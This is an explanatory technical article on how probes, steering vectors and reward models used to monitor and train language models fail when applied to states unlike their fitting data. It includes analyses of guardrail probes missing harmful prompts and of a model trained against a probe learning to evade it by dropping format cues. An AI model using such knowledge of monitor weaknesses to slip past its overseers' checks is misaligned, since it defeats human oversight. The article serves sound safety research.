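# Probes, steering vectors and reward models used on states they were not fitted on

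## What control signals are and where they are fitted and used

A control signal is a quantity fitted on data from a language model and then used to monitor, steer or train that model. Three kinds are common. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to score some property of the text, such as whether a request is dangerous. A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to that internal activity while the model writes, to change its behaviour. A reward model is a second model that scores answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

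These signals are also used outside laboratories. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes Google uses to detect misuse of its Gemini models. Reward models are older and more widespread. They are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT possible.

Probes, steering vectors and reward models are all fitted on examples, which usually differ from the cases they are later used on. For example, a developer might fit a probe on one-line questions and then run it on prompts that contain whole code repositories. Sometimes this does no harm, but sometimes the signal becomes useless while the metric people check most often stays the same.

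### Hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it first looks up a vector, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. The revision is additive: every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After $\ell$ layers it is

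$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \Delta^{(1)} + \Delta^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta^{(\ell)},$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $\Delta^{(k)}$ is whatever layer $k$ added. The hidden state (or activation) of a token at a layer is this total at that point. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens. Attention can draw only on the current token and earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). A hidden state therefore depends only on the text up to and including its token, and only the last token's state can reflect the whole text. The same word has different hidden states in a quiz question and an email because the preceding text differs. Fitting a signal on "the model's hidden states" therefore means choosing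 certain texts, certain tokens within them, a layer and a version of the model, whether or not each choice is deliberate.

### The three signals

A linear probe computes

$$\text{score}(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

with one weight in $w$ for each entry of the hidden state and a single offset $b$. Logistic regression finds the weights. It turns each score into a probability with the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the labelled examples get probabilities as close to their labels as possible. For a guardrail against harmful requests, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, start from 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and hold out a fifth of these to choose the layer and other settings.

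That formula scores one hidden state, and a text has many. Pooling is the rule that turns the per-token values into one score for the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compare six such rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over a sliding window, and two weighted averages. The choice matters a good deal. Take a text of four tokens with scores −1, −1, 6 and −1. Its mean is 0.75, its maximum is 6 and its last-token score is −1, so with an alarm at anything above zero two of the rules flag the text and one lets it through. (With a linear probe and the mean, one can equally average the hidden states first and score the average. The result is identical.)

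A steering vector also lives in the space of hidden states, but engineers write it into the model instead of reading a score off it. The simplest recipe takes hidden states from examples that show a behaviour and from examples that show its opposite, and subtracts the averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ over positive examples}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ over negative examples}).$$

During generation, the engineers add $\alpha v$ to $h$ at a chosen layer. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes away. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their examples from two-option questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter, and they took the hidden state at that letter. The subtraction cancels whatever the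 two versions share but leaves any systematic difference in the vector, wanted or unwanted. Large multipliers made the generated text worse, so the researchers kept $\alpha$ in a moderate range.

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice, links those picks to a number $R$ for each answer:

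$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred to answer 2}) = \sigma(R_1 - R_2).$$

A difference of 1 means that people should prefer the first answer about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. Fitting minimises $-\log \sigma(R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "logistic regression on reward differences". Because the formula uses only differences, adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

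The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises the procedure in three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model on them, then optimise the first model against the reward. This procedure is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

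### Fitting states and application states

A signal's fitting states are the hidden states or outputs it was fitted on, and its application states are the ones it is later used on. The definition includes outputs because reward models score the text a model produces, not its hidden states. The table lists the fitting and application states for one use of each signal.

| Signal and use | Fitting states | Application states |
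|---|---|---|
| Probe that flags high-stakes conversations (McKenzie and colleagues) | Hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B, layer 31 of 80, on messages that GPT-4o wrote to order | Hidden states of the same model and layer on medical notes, red-teaming prompts and other material, mostly written by people |
| Steering vector for a behaviour such as flattery (Panickssery and colleagues) | Hidden states of Llama 2 Chat at one token, the answer letter of a two-option question | Hidden states of the same model at every token after the prompt, in free-form answers |
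| Reward model for InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Answers that mostly came from models before reinforcement learning | Answers from the model that reinforcement learning is changing |

All three projects worked despite the wide gap in each row. The probe reached an average AUROC (a measure of ranking, explained below) above 0.91 on the unfamiliar datasets. The steering vectors shifted free-form answers in the intended direction for all seven behaviours, as rated by GPT-4. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. A difference between fitting and application states therefore does not prove that a signal is broken, but it is a reason to measure the signal on the application states.

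Text is on-policy if the model under study produced it in its normal operation, and off-policy if people or other models wrote it, or if the model wrote it under artificial instructions. The steering questions are off-policy because the researchers appended both letters to every question, and the model itself would have chosen at most one of them. On-policy data can also become off-policy during training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual course of RLHF, in which the compared answers come from the model that training starts from. Those answers are on-policy at first, but after some thousands of updates the model writes differently and they are off-policy.

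### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

To use a monitoring probe's score, someone usually sets a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate but increases the false negative rate.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it needs no threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means harmless cases tend to score higher.

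An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A probe with a threshold of 0 scores ten texts, A to J. When the same ten requests arrive in a new format, every score rises by 6.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful? | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Score, old format | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
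| Score, new format | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

There are 25 ways to pair a harmful text with a harmless one. The harmful text scores higher in all 25 pairs in both the old and new formats, so AUROC is 1 in both. In the old format, the threshold also classifies every text correctly. In the new format, every score exceeds 0, so the probe flags all ten texts. The false positive rate is 100%, the false negative rate is 0%, and half the decisions are wrong. If the scores had fallen by 6 instead, the probe would have missed every harmful text, and half the decisions would again have been wrong despite an AUROC of 1. In the first case, a new threshold of 6 would correct every error because the probe still separates the two groups.

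Real probes do this too. Shire and Kim set a threshold that at most 1% of harmless prompts reached, then kept the probe and threshold fixed when they replaced the model with its next version. In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral-7B to the instruction-tuned version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC slipped from 0.917 to 0.911. When they fitted a new probe on the instruction-tuned version and used it on the next version, the scores fell instead. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%, and AUROC again hardly changed. The false positive rate stayed within a factor of two in 7 of their 18 comparisons.

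A change of wording can have the same effect even when the model stays the same. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that, for probes on medical questions, a threshold tuned on one style of writing does not transfer to another, even where AUROC does.

A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold a deployer needs, even when that threshold is set correctly. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. Even that rate produces many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If a service gets a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms while catching 43 real cases. This is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a closer look by a second system,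 but not if it blocks the user. Kramár and colleagues account for this problem when choosing a threshold by weighting the error rate on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

### Why the two sets so often differ

Most people who build a control signal fit it on data unlike the data it will be used on, partly because harmful behaviour is rare. A developer who looks for a thousand real examples of a model helping with a cyberattack will mostly find ordinary coding questions, and for some behaviours there may be no real examples yet. McKenzie and colleagues note that on-policy data on dangerous behaviour can be scarce or unavailable, and they use the gap between their probe's results on invented texts and on real ones to estimate how probes might perform in that situation.

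Labels also cost money, and the expensive ones are the hardest to replace. Cybersecurity specialists curated and labelled the short attack prompts for the Gemini probes, in a field where harmful requests closely resemble ordinary defensive ones. Preference data is slow to collect and noisy. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Teams that have paid for such a dataset tend to reuse it on new models and for purposes its collectors did not intend.

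Fitting probes on long texts takes a lot of memory. A hidden state with 4,096 entries at two bytes each takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a prompt of a million tokens produces about 8 gigabytes at a single layer, and fitting a probe takes thousands of prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. When they also trained a probe on long prompts, the cost of training rose 22-fold, mainly because the data no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. They trained their other probes only on short prompts.

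More money or patience would ease all of these difficulties. It would not help where the use of the signal itself creates the new states. Steering is the simplest case. If a probe reads a layer at which engineers add $\alpha v$, its score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha\,(w \cdot v),$$

so every score shifts by the same amount, $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, exactly as in the ten-text example. The later layers then compute on vectors that the unsteered model may never have produced.

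Training against a reward model has a similar effect over a longer period. Each update moves the model towards answers that score well, and increasingly these are unlike any answers that labellers have compared. Collecting new comparisons after every update would solve this, but Ackermann and colleagues rule it out as too slow and too costly. Ouyang and colleagues collected some comparisons on answers from models already in reinforcement learning, though most of their comparisons came from earlier models. They also penalised the new model at each token for departing from the probabilities of the model it started from. This keeps the states the reward model is used on closer to those it was fitted on, but it also limits how much the model's behaviour changes.

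## Why a signal that works on one set of states fails on another

A control signal can fail on new states for four reasons, and fixing one often doesn't help with another. For example, a new threshold fixes a probe whose scores have all risen, but not one that learned to recognise the layout of the harmful examples.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Symptom on the application states | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
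| Spurious feature | The signal uses a feature that accompanied the property only in the fitting data | AUROC falls, sometimes below 0.5 | Fitting data in which the feature and the property vary separately |
| Score shift | All scores move by a similar amount | AUROC holds, but error rates at the old threshold change | A new threshold |
| Changed direction | The model represents the property along another direction | AUROC falls, and a refitted signal does well | Refitting |
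| Feedback | Using the signal changes the states | Performance gets worse as the use continues or gets stronger | New data from states that the signal's use produces |

Real failures often mix these causes, so it helps to look at an artificial case first.

### An example with two features

In a simple example, hidden states have only two entries, a content feature $c$ that measures how dangerous a request is and a format feature $f$ that measures something incidental, such as how much the text looks like a numbered list. Within each class (harmless or harmful), the two features are independent and follow normal distributions with variance 1. In the fitting data, harmless texts average 0 on both features, while harmful texts average 1 on content and 3 on format, perhaps because the harmful texts all came from one website.

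Subtracting the class means gives the direction (1, 3), so the probe's score is $c + 3f$. No linear probe ranks this fitting data better, and logistic regression would find the same direction given enough examples. Real probes can be nearly this simple. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied probes that detect hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in three models of about 7 billion parameters. A single difference between class means accounted for most of the signal, and detection fell to chance when they removed that direction. They used matched pairs of examples, so the result may differ on messier data.

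In the example, harmless texts have an average score of 0 and harmful texts an average of $1 \times 1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$. Within each class the score has variance $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$, or a standard deviation of 3.16. The difference between the scores of a random harmful text and a random harmless one has mean 10 and variance 20, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{10}{\sqrt{20}}\right) = \Phi(2.24) \approx 0.99,$$

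where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A threshold of 5, midway between the two averages, lies 1.58 standard deviations from each. The false positive and false negative rates are therefore both about 6%.

Nine of the ten points that separate the classes come from format. Content alone would give an AUROC of $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$. Testing the probe on held-out texts from the same collection will give 0.99, with no sign that most of the separation comes from format.

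### Spurious features

Now suppose the probe runs on texts whose layout is unrelated to harm. Harmful texts still average 1 on content, but they average 0 on format. Their average score drops from 10 to 1, and AUROC drops to $\Phi(1/\sqrt{20}) = \Phi(0.22) \approx 0.59$. At the old threshold, the probe misses 90% of harmful texts.

If harmful texts average −1 on format, their average score is $1 - 3 = -2$, below the harmless average. AUROC is then $\Phi(-2/\sqrt{20}) = \Phi(-0.45) \approx 0.33$, so the probe ranks a random harmless text above a random harmful one about 67% of the time.

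Refitting on these new texts gives the direction (1, −1). The gap between the class averages is 2 and the difference between two random scores has variance 4, so AUROC rises to $\Phi(2/\sqrt{4}) = \Phi(1) \approx 0.84$. Content alone gives only 0.76, and the rest comes from the new link between format and harm. On the original data, the refitted probe would have an AUROC of only $\Phi(-2/\sqrt{4}) = \Phi(-1) \approx 0.16$. A probe that ignores format scores 0.76 on all three datasets. It is probably the one to deploy if the format of future texts is unknown, although it would score far below the (1, 3) probe on the original data.

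*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) trained probes to predict when an agent that operates web pages would hallucinate a page element. It then used a probe's weights as a steering vector to test whether the direction influenced the agent's output. It concluded that the direction was entangled with the format of the agent's actions and did not encode hallucination alone.

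A probe trained on data that controls for one spurious feature can still rely on others. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. "How can I kill a Python process?" is one of the safe prompts, so a probe that only detected the word "kill" would do badly. The probes beat text-only classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, but the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on prompts from other sources. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

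### Score shifts

If format rises by 1 in both classes of the fitting data, perhaps because a deployer started wrapping every request in a template, every score rises by 3. The class averages are still 10 apart, so AUROC stays at 0.99. But harmless texts now average 3, and the threshold of 5 is only $2/3.16 = 0.63$ standard deviations above them. The false positive rate rises from 6% to 26%, while the false negative rate falls from 6% to under 1%. Raising the threshold to 8 restores the original error rates.

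A deployer can sometimes notice such a shift without labels, because the average score over all traffic also rises by 3. But that average would also rise if more harmful requests arrived, so it is safer to check a sample of requests known to be harmless. These are usually easy to get, and they are enough to reset a threshold to a chosen false positive rate.

The ranking and the scale of the scores often change together. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* describes probes trained on textbook prose to output the probability that a medical answer is correct. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on questions in patients' wording, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text. AUROC changed much less, falling from 0.81 on textbook prose to between 0.68 and 0.73 on the other styles.

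Those cutoffs are noisy, because the researchers picked each one on the same 200 statements that they used to measure accuracy. Keeping a cutoff of 0.5 throughout would have lowered accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points compared with the best cutoff for each style. The shift is easier to see in a probe on Gemma-3-4B. On clinical notes, its accuracy and F1 score at a cutoff of 0.5 imply that it accepted only 15 of the 200 statements, though 100 were correct. Moving the cutoff close to 0 raised accuracy from 54% to 62%. Changing the cutoff could not raise it further, because AUROC had also fallen, from 0.77 to 0.61.

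### Changed directions

In the cases so far, the content feature kept the same direction in the hidden state. The model could instead represent the whole difference between harmful and harmless texts along another direction. Suppose harmful texts now average 3 on the first entry and −1 on the second. The classes are as far apart as before, since (3, −1) is as long as (1, 3), but the new direction is at right angles to the old one. The old probe gives harmful texts an average score of $3 - 3 = 0$, the same as harmless ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. Refitting the probe brings the AUROC back to 0.99.

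A right angle is the extreme case. If the difference between the classes turns by an angle $\theta$ and keeps its length, the gap in the old probe's scores shrinks from 10 to $10\cos\theta$, and

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{10\cos\theta}{\sqrt{20}}\right).$$

This gives about 0.97 at 30° and 0.87 at 60°, so a rotation that looks large can have little effect on this value. The threshold is more sensitive. If the average for harmless texts stays at 0, a 30° rotation doubles the share of harmful texts missed from 6% to 12%.

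Tsatsos measured such rotations in four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on text from its stronger R1 model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. For the reasoning models, the cosine rule predicts that the old probe keeps 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but it kept 88% to 98%. The rule assumes that hidden states vary equally in every direction, and real ones do not. After a model update, the old probe's measured performance is therefore a better basis for deciding whether to discard it than the size of the rotation.

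Changing the task can reduce performance far more than these changes of model. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear probes for whether an answer is correct have roughly orthogonal directions on different tasks. Performance still dropped substantially when probes were trained on a mixture of all the tasks except the one they were tested on. This is because a direction orthogonal to each of several others is also orthogonal to every weighted sum of them, so no mixture of the old directions can recover the new one.

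Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found that probes that predict how reliable a model's answers are can also do worse when trained on a different task. They scored the probes on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering of the answers and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when trained on data from the test task, but 0.35 when trained on summarisation. A probe on the top layer went from 0.54 to −0.14, so it now tended to rank less reliable answers above more reliable ones. Other researchers have measured a reversal in a deception probe. Linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the information was still in the hidden states. The researchers conclude that its relation to those states had changed.

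However, a successful refit cannot show why the old probe failed. In the two-feature example, refitting helps both when the harmful class moves to (3, −1) and when only its format changes. Distinguishing these cases requires varying the suspected feature while holding the property fixed.

In one medical study, probes trained on questions from MedQA, a US medical exam dataset, fell from an average AUROC of 0.78 to 0.56 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 100 of the Indian questions as long case descriptions in the American style, leaving the answers unchanged. AUROC stayed at 0.56, so the question format did not explain the drop. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the training texts, rewrote both the questions and the answers, AUROC rose to 0.73.

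The old direction therefore still worked on Indian exam material, and the answers caused most of the failure. The researchers suspect that the original wrong answers are harder to tell from right ones, but they note that the comparison is sensitive to a surface property of the rewritten texts. If the rewriting left a mark on wrong answers, the recovery to 0.73 could come partly from a spurious feature.

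### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Statisticians have a standard name for one kind of mismatch between two datasets. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation of the label to the input does not. For a hidden state $h$ and a label $y$, this means

$$p_{\text{fit}}(h) \neq p_{\text{app}}(h), \qquad p_{\text{fit}}(y \mid h) = p_{\text{app}}(y \mid h).$$

People often use the term for any change in the data, but most of the cases above violate the second condition. Take a state with $c = 0.5$ and $f = 3$, and suppose that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. In the fitting data, the log-odds that a text is harmful are $c + 3f - 5$. For this state they are 4.5, so the probability that the text is harmful is 99%. When format no longer differs between the classes, the log-odds become $c - 0.5$ and the probability for the same state is 50%. When format rises by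 1 in both classes, the log-odds become $c + 3f - 8$ and the probability is 82%. Both changes violate the condition because they alter the label's relation to the state. A changed direction also violates it.

A spurious feature fits the definition if the hidden state determines the label. Suppose a text is harmful exactly when $c$ is above 0.5. Then a given state keeps its label even if the link between format and content changes. A probe that gives weight to format can still fail, even though every state in the fitting data is labelled correctly.

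The right output for a given state often stays the same even when the system itself changes which states occur. People's opinion of a particular answer does not change when a reward model makes such answers more common. Likewise, the right way to steer a car at a given point on a track does not depend on who drove it there. This is less clear for steering a language model, because a state reached by steering may not represent what the same state represents in ordinary text.

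The definition matters because covariate shift has a general correction, importance weighting. The aim is to minimise the loss $L$ on the application states using only labels from the fitting states. One multiplies each fitting example's loss by

$$w(h) = \frac{p_{\text{app}}(h)}{p_{\text{fit}}(h)}.$$

The weights cancel the difference between the two sets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{fit}}[w(h)\,L] = \sum_{h,y} p_{\text{fit}}(h)\,\frac{p_{\text{app}}(h)}{p_{\text{fit}}(h)}\,p(y \mid h)\,L = \sum_{h,y} p_{\text{app}}(h)\,p(y \mid h)\,L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{app}}[L].$$

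The last step is valid only if $p(y \mid h)$ is the same in both sets. If it differs, the weighted loss applies the old labels to the new states, and the fitted model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. The division also requires $p_{\text{fit}}(h) > 0$ wherever application states occur.

Suppose 90 of 100 fitting prompts are short and 10 are long, while half the prompts in use are long. To match that mix, each short fitting prompt gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each long one gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. If the fitting data has no long prompts, weighting can't make up for their absence.

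Weighting reduces the effective number of examples even where the sets overlap. In this example a few long prompts dominate the fit, so the 100 weighted examples carry about as much information as 36 unweighted ones, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. For normally distributed states whose means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations along one feature, the effective number is smaller than the actual number by a factor of $e^{\delta^2}$. This factor is 2.7 for a difference of 1 and about 8,100 for a difference of 3. If ten independent features each differ by 1, it is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Hidden states have thousands of entries, so weighting them directly can easily become useless.

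Partial weighting is a common compromise. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's version, which raises each weight to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on factors that are usually unknown, such as how severe the shift is and how noisy the labels are.

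Sometimes no correction is necessary. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains that if the family of models contains the true relation between input and label, ordinary fitting finds it given enough data, even under covariate shift. The shift does serious harm when the family is too simple to contain that relation, because the best-fitting model then depends on where the data lies. This is a concern for linear probes, which are very simple models. Reward models are more flexible, but Ackermann and colleagues still use weights of this kind to correct theirs.

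### Feedback

Suppose a developer trains a model to write texts that the two-feature probe scores low. The smallest change that lowers a harmful text's score by 10 is to subtract (1, 3) from its state, and nine of those ten points come from format. If format is also easier to change than content, the model may learn to drop the format and keep the content. If it does, harmful texts average (1, 0), and the probe's AUROC on the model's new texts is 0.59. Format was a good predictor before this training, which made it a spurious feature.

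In imitation learning, a controller learns to copy an expert, for example by predicting how a human driver would steer from what the camera shows. The usual method trains the controller as an ordinary classifier on the expert's recordings. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, because the controller's own actions determine what it sees next, its errors can grow with the square of the number of steps.

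The argument is short. Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and suppose the controller disagrees with the expert on a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. Until its first disagreement, the controller is on the expert's path. The chance that it leaves that path at some point is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. After that it may meet states unlike any in its fitting data, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Writing $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the controller and $\pi^*$ for the expert, we get

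$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

When a program's predictions become its next inputs, its mistakes can, in the worst case, grow much faster than the length of the sequence. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training, it receives the correct previous item and errs 1% of the time. In use, it is given its own previous output. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes over 10 items and 29 over 100, so a sequence ten times as long has about 55 times as many expected mistakes. With correct inputs, the program would make an expected 0.1 mistakes over 10 items and 1 over 100.

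Linear growth is possible if the controller is accurate on the states that it visits itself. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the controller's rate of disagreement with the expert on those states. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine handing the task from the expert to the controller one step at a time: the controller acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest. Extending the controller's turn from $t-1$ to $t$ steps changes only the action at step $t$. That adds at most $u$, and only if the two disagree there. Summing over all $T$ steps gives

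$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The improvement depends on $u$, which stays small even on long tasks if an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to train a controller that is accurate on the states it reaches itself. The first controller learns from recordings of the expert. The researchers then run it, ask the expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached, add these answers to the data and fit a new controller on all the data collected so far. They repeat this process with each new controller.

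They prove that one of the resulting controllers has an error rate on its own states close to that of the best single controller on all the collected data. The proof requires either a loss function that is bounded and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) or another learning method with a similar guarantee. The number of rounds must also be roughly proportional to $T$, or to $T^2$ if each round provides only a few runs. If no controller in the chosen family does well on all the collected states, the guaranteed error rate can still be high.

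The experiments show that additional data from the expert may help very little. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a controller trained only on a human's laps did not improve when researchers added more laps. The laps were nearly identical, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Controllers trained only on its games often got stuck against obstacles, where the planner had never been. Controllers trained with DAgger ended up in those positions too, but the planner then supplied the right action, and the controllers learned to get free.

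The same loop appears when a classifier guides a generative model. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (Oertell, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. A small classifier can push each step towards images with a higher reward. If it is trained only on unguided images, it soon has to score partly finished images that its own guidance has altered. The ratio $p_{\text{app}}/p_{\text{fit}}$ can be as large as $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward and $\eta$ is the strength of the guidance. That is about 7 when $\eta R$ is 2, but about 22,000 when $\eta R$ is 10, which is far too large for importance weighting.

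Oertell and colleagues adapted DAgger. They guide generation partway with the current classifier, let the unguided model finish the image, record the image's reward and refit the classifier on all the data so far. Their reward function scores any new image automatically, so new labels are easy to get. If the new states needed human labels, people would have to label more of them in every round.

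## Choosing the examples on which a probe is fitted

A probe uses whatever separates the two classes in its fitting data, so the first decision is which texts to fit it on, including who wrote them. Variety, accurate labels and having examples of both classes from each source seem to matter more than using on-policy text. On-policy text is a natural choice because the probe will run on the model's own output, but there is little evidence for it.

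### Probes for harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same pair of collections.

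The researchers then ran the probes on three other collections: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The probes flagged between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of each collection that the probes flagged.

| Model | Harmful fitting data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
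|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. As evidence, they trained a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. It scored between 84% and 100% when they trained and tested it on the same pairs of collections, mostly above 95%. This is a good reason to distrust the 98%, because if a classifier can score that well by counting words, a high score doesn't show that a probe has learned anything deeper. But it doesn't show that the probe relies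 on the same words as the classifier. To show that, one would have to run both on HarmBench and see whether they miss the same prompts.

Their rewriting experiment is more convincing. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes fitted on the original harmful prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their sentence patterns, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. The content was harmless both times, so the wording must have caused most of the false positives.

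However, this only concerns false alarms. A probe that flags anything resembling AdvBench and passes everything else would also do well on the paraphrases. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would test whether the probe misses harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. Some of the rewrites are also odd English, because GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding words and was given "lauder clothes" as a suggested replacement for "launder money".

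When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on every collection. Probes fitted on a different layer, in the middle of the same three models, still identified at most 46% of the AdvBench prompts as harmful.

### A moved threshold or a lost ranking

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so its figures give only the share that the probe scores above the threshold. That share alone doesn't show whether the scores have shifted, which a new threshold would fix, or whether the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

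Dolly helps a little, because the probes scored it with the same threshold. Let $f$ be the share of Dolly prompts that a probe flags and $t$ the share of HarmBench prompts that it catches, and draw one prompt from each. With probability $t(1-f)$ the harmful prompt is above the threshold and the harmless one below it, so the harmful one certainly scores higher. With probability $f(1-t)$ it certainly scores lower. In all other cases both prompts are on the same side and their order is unknown. Therefore

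$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t).$$

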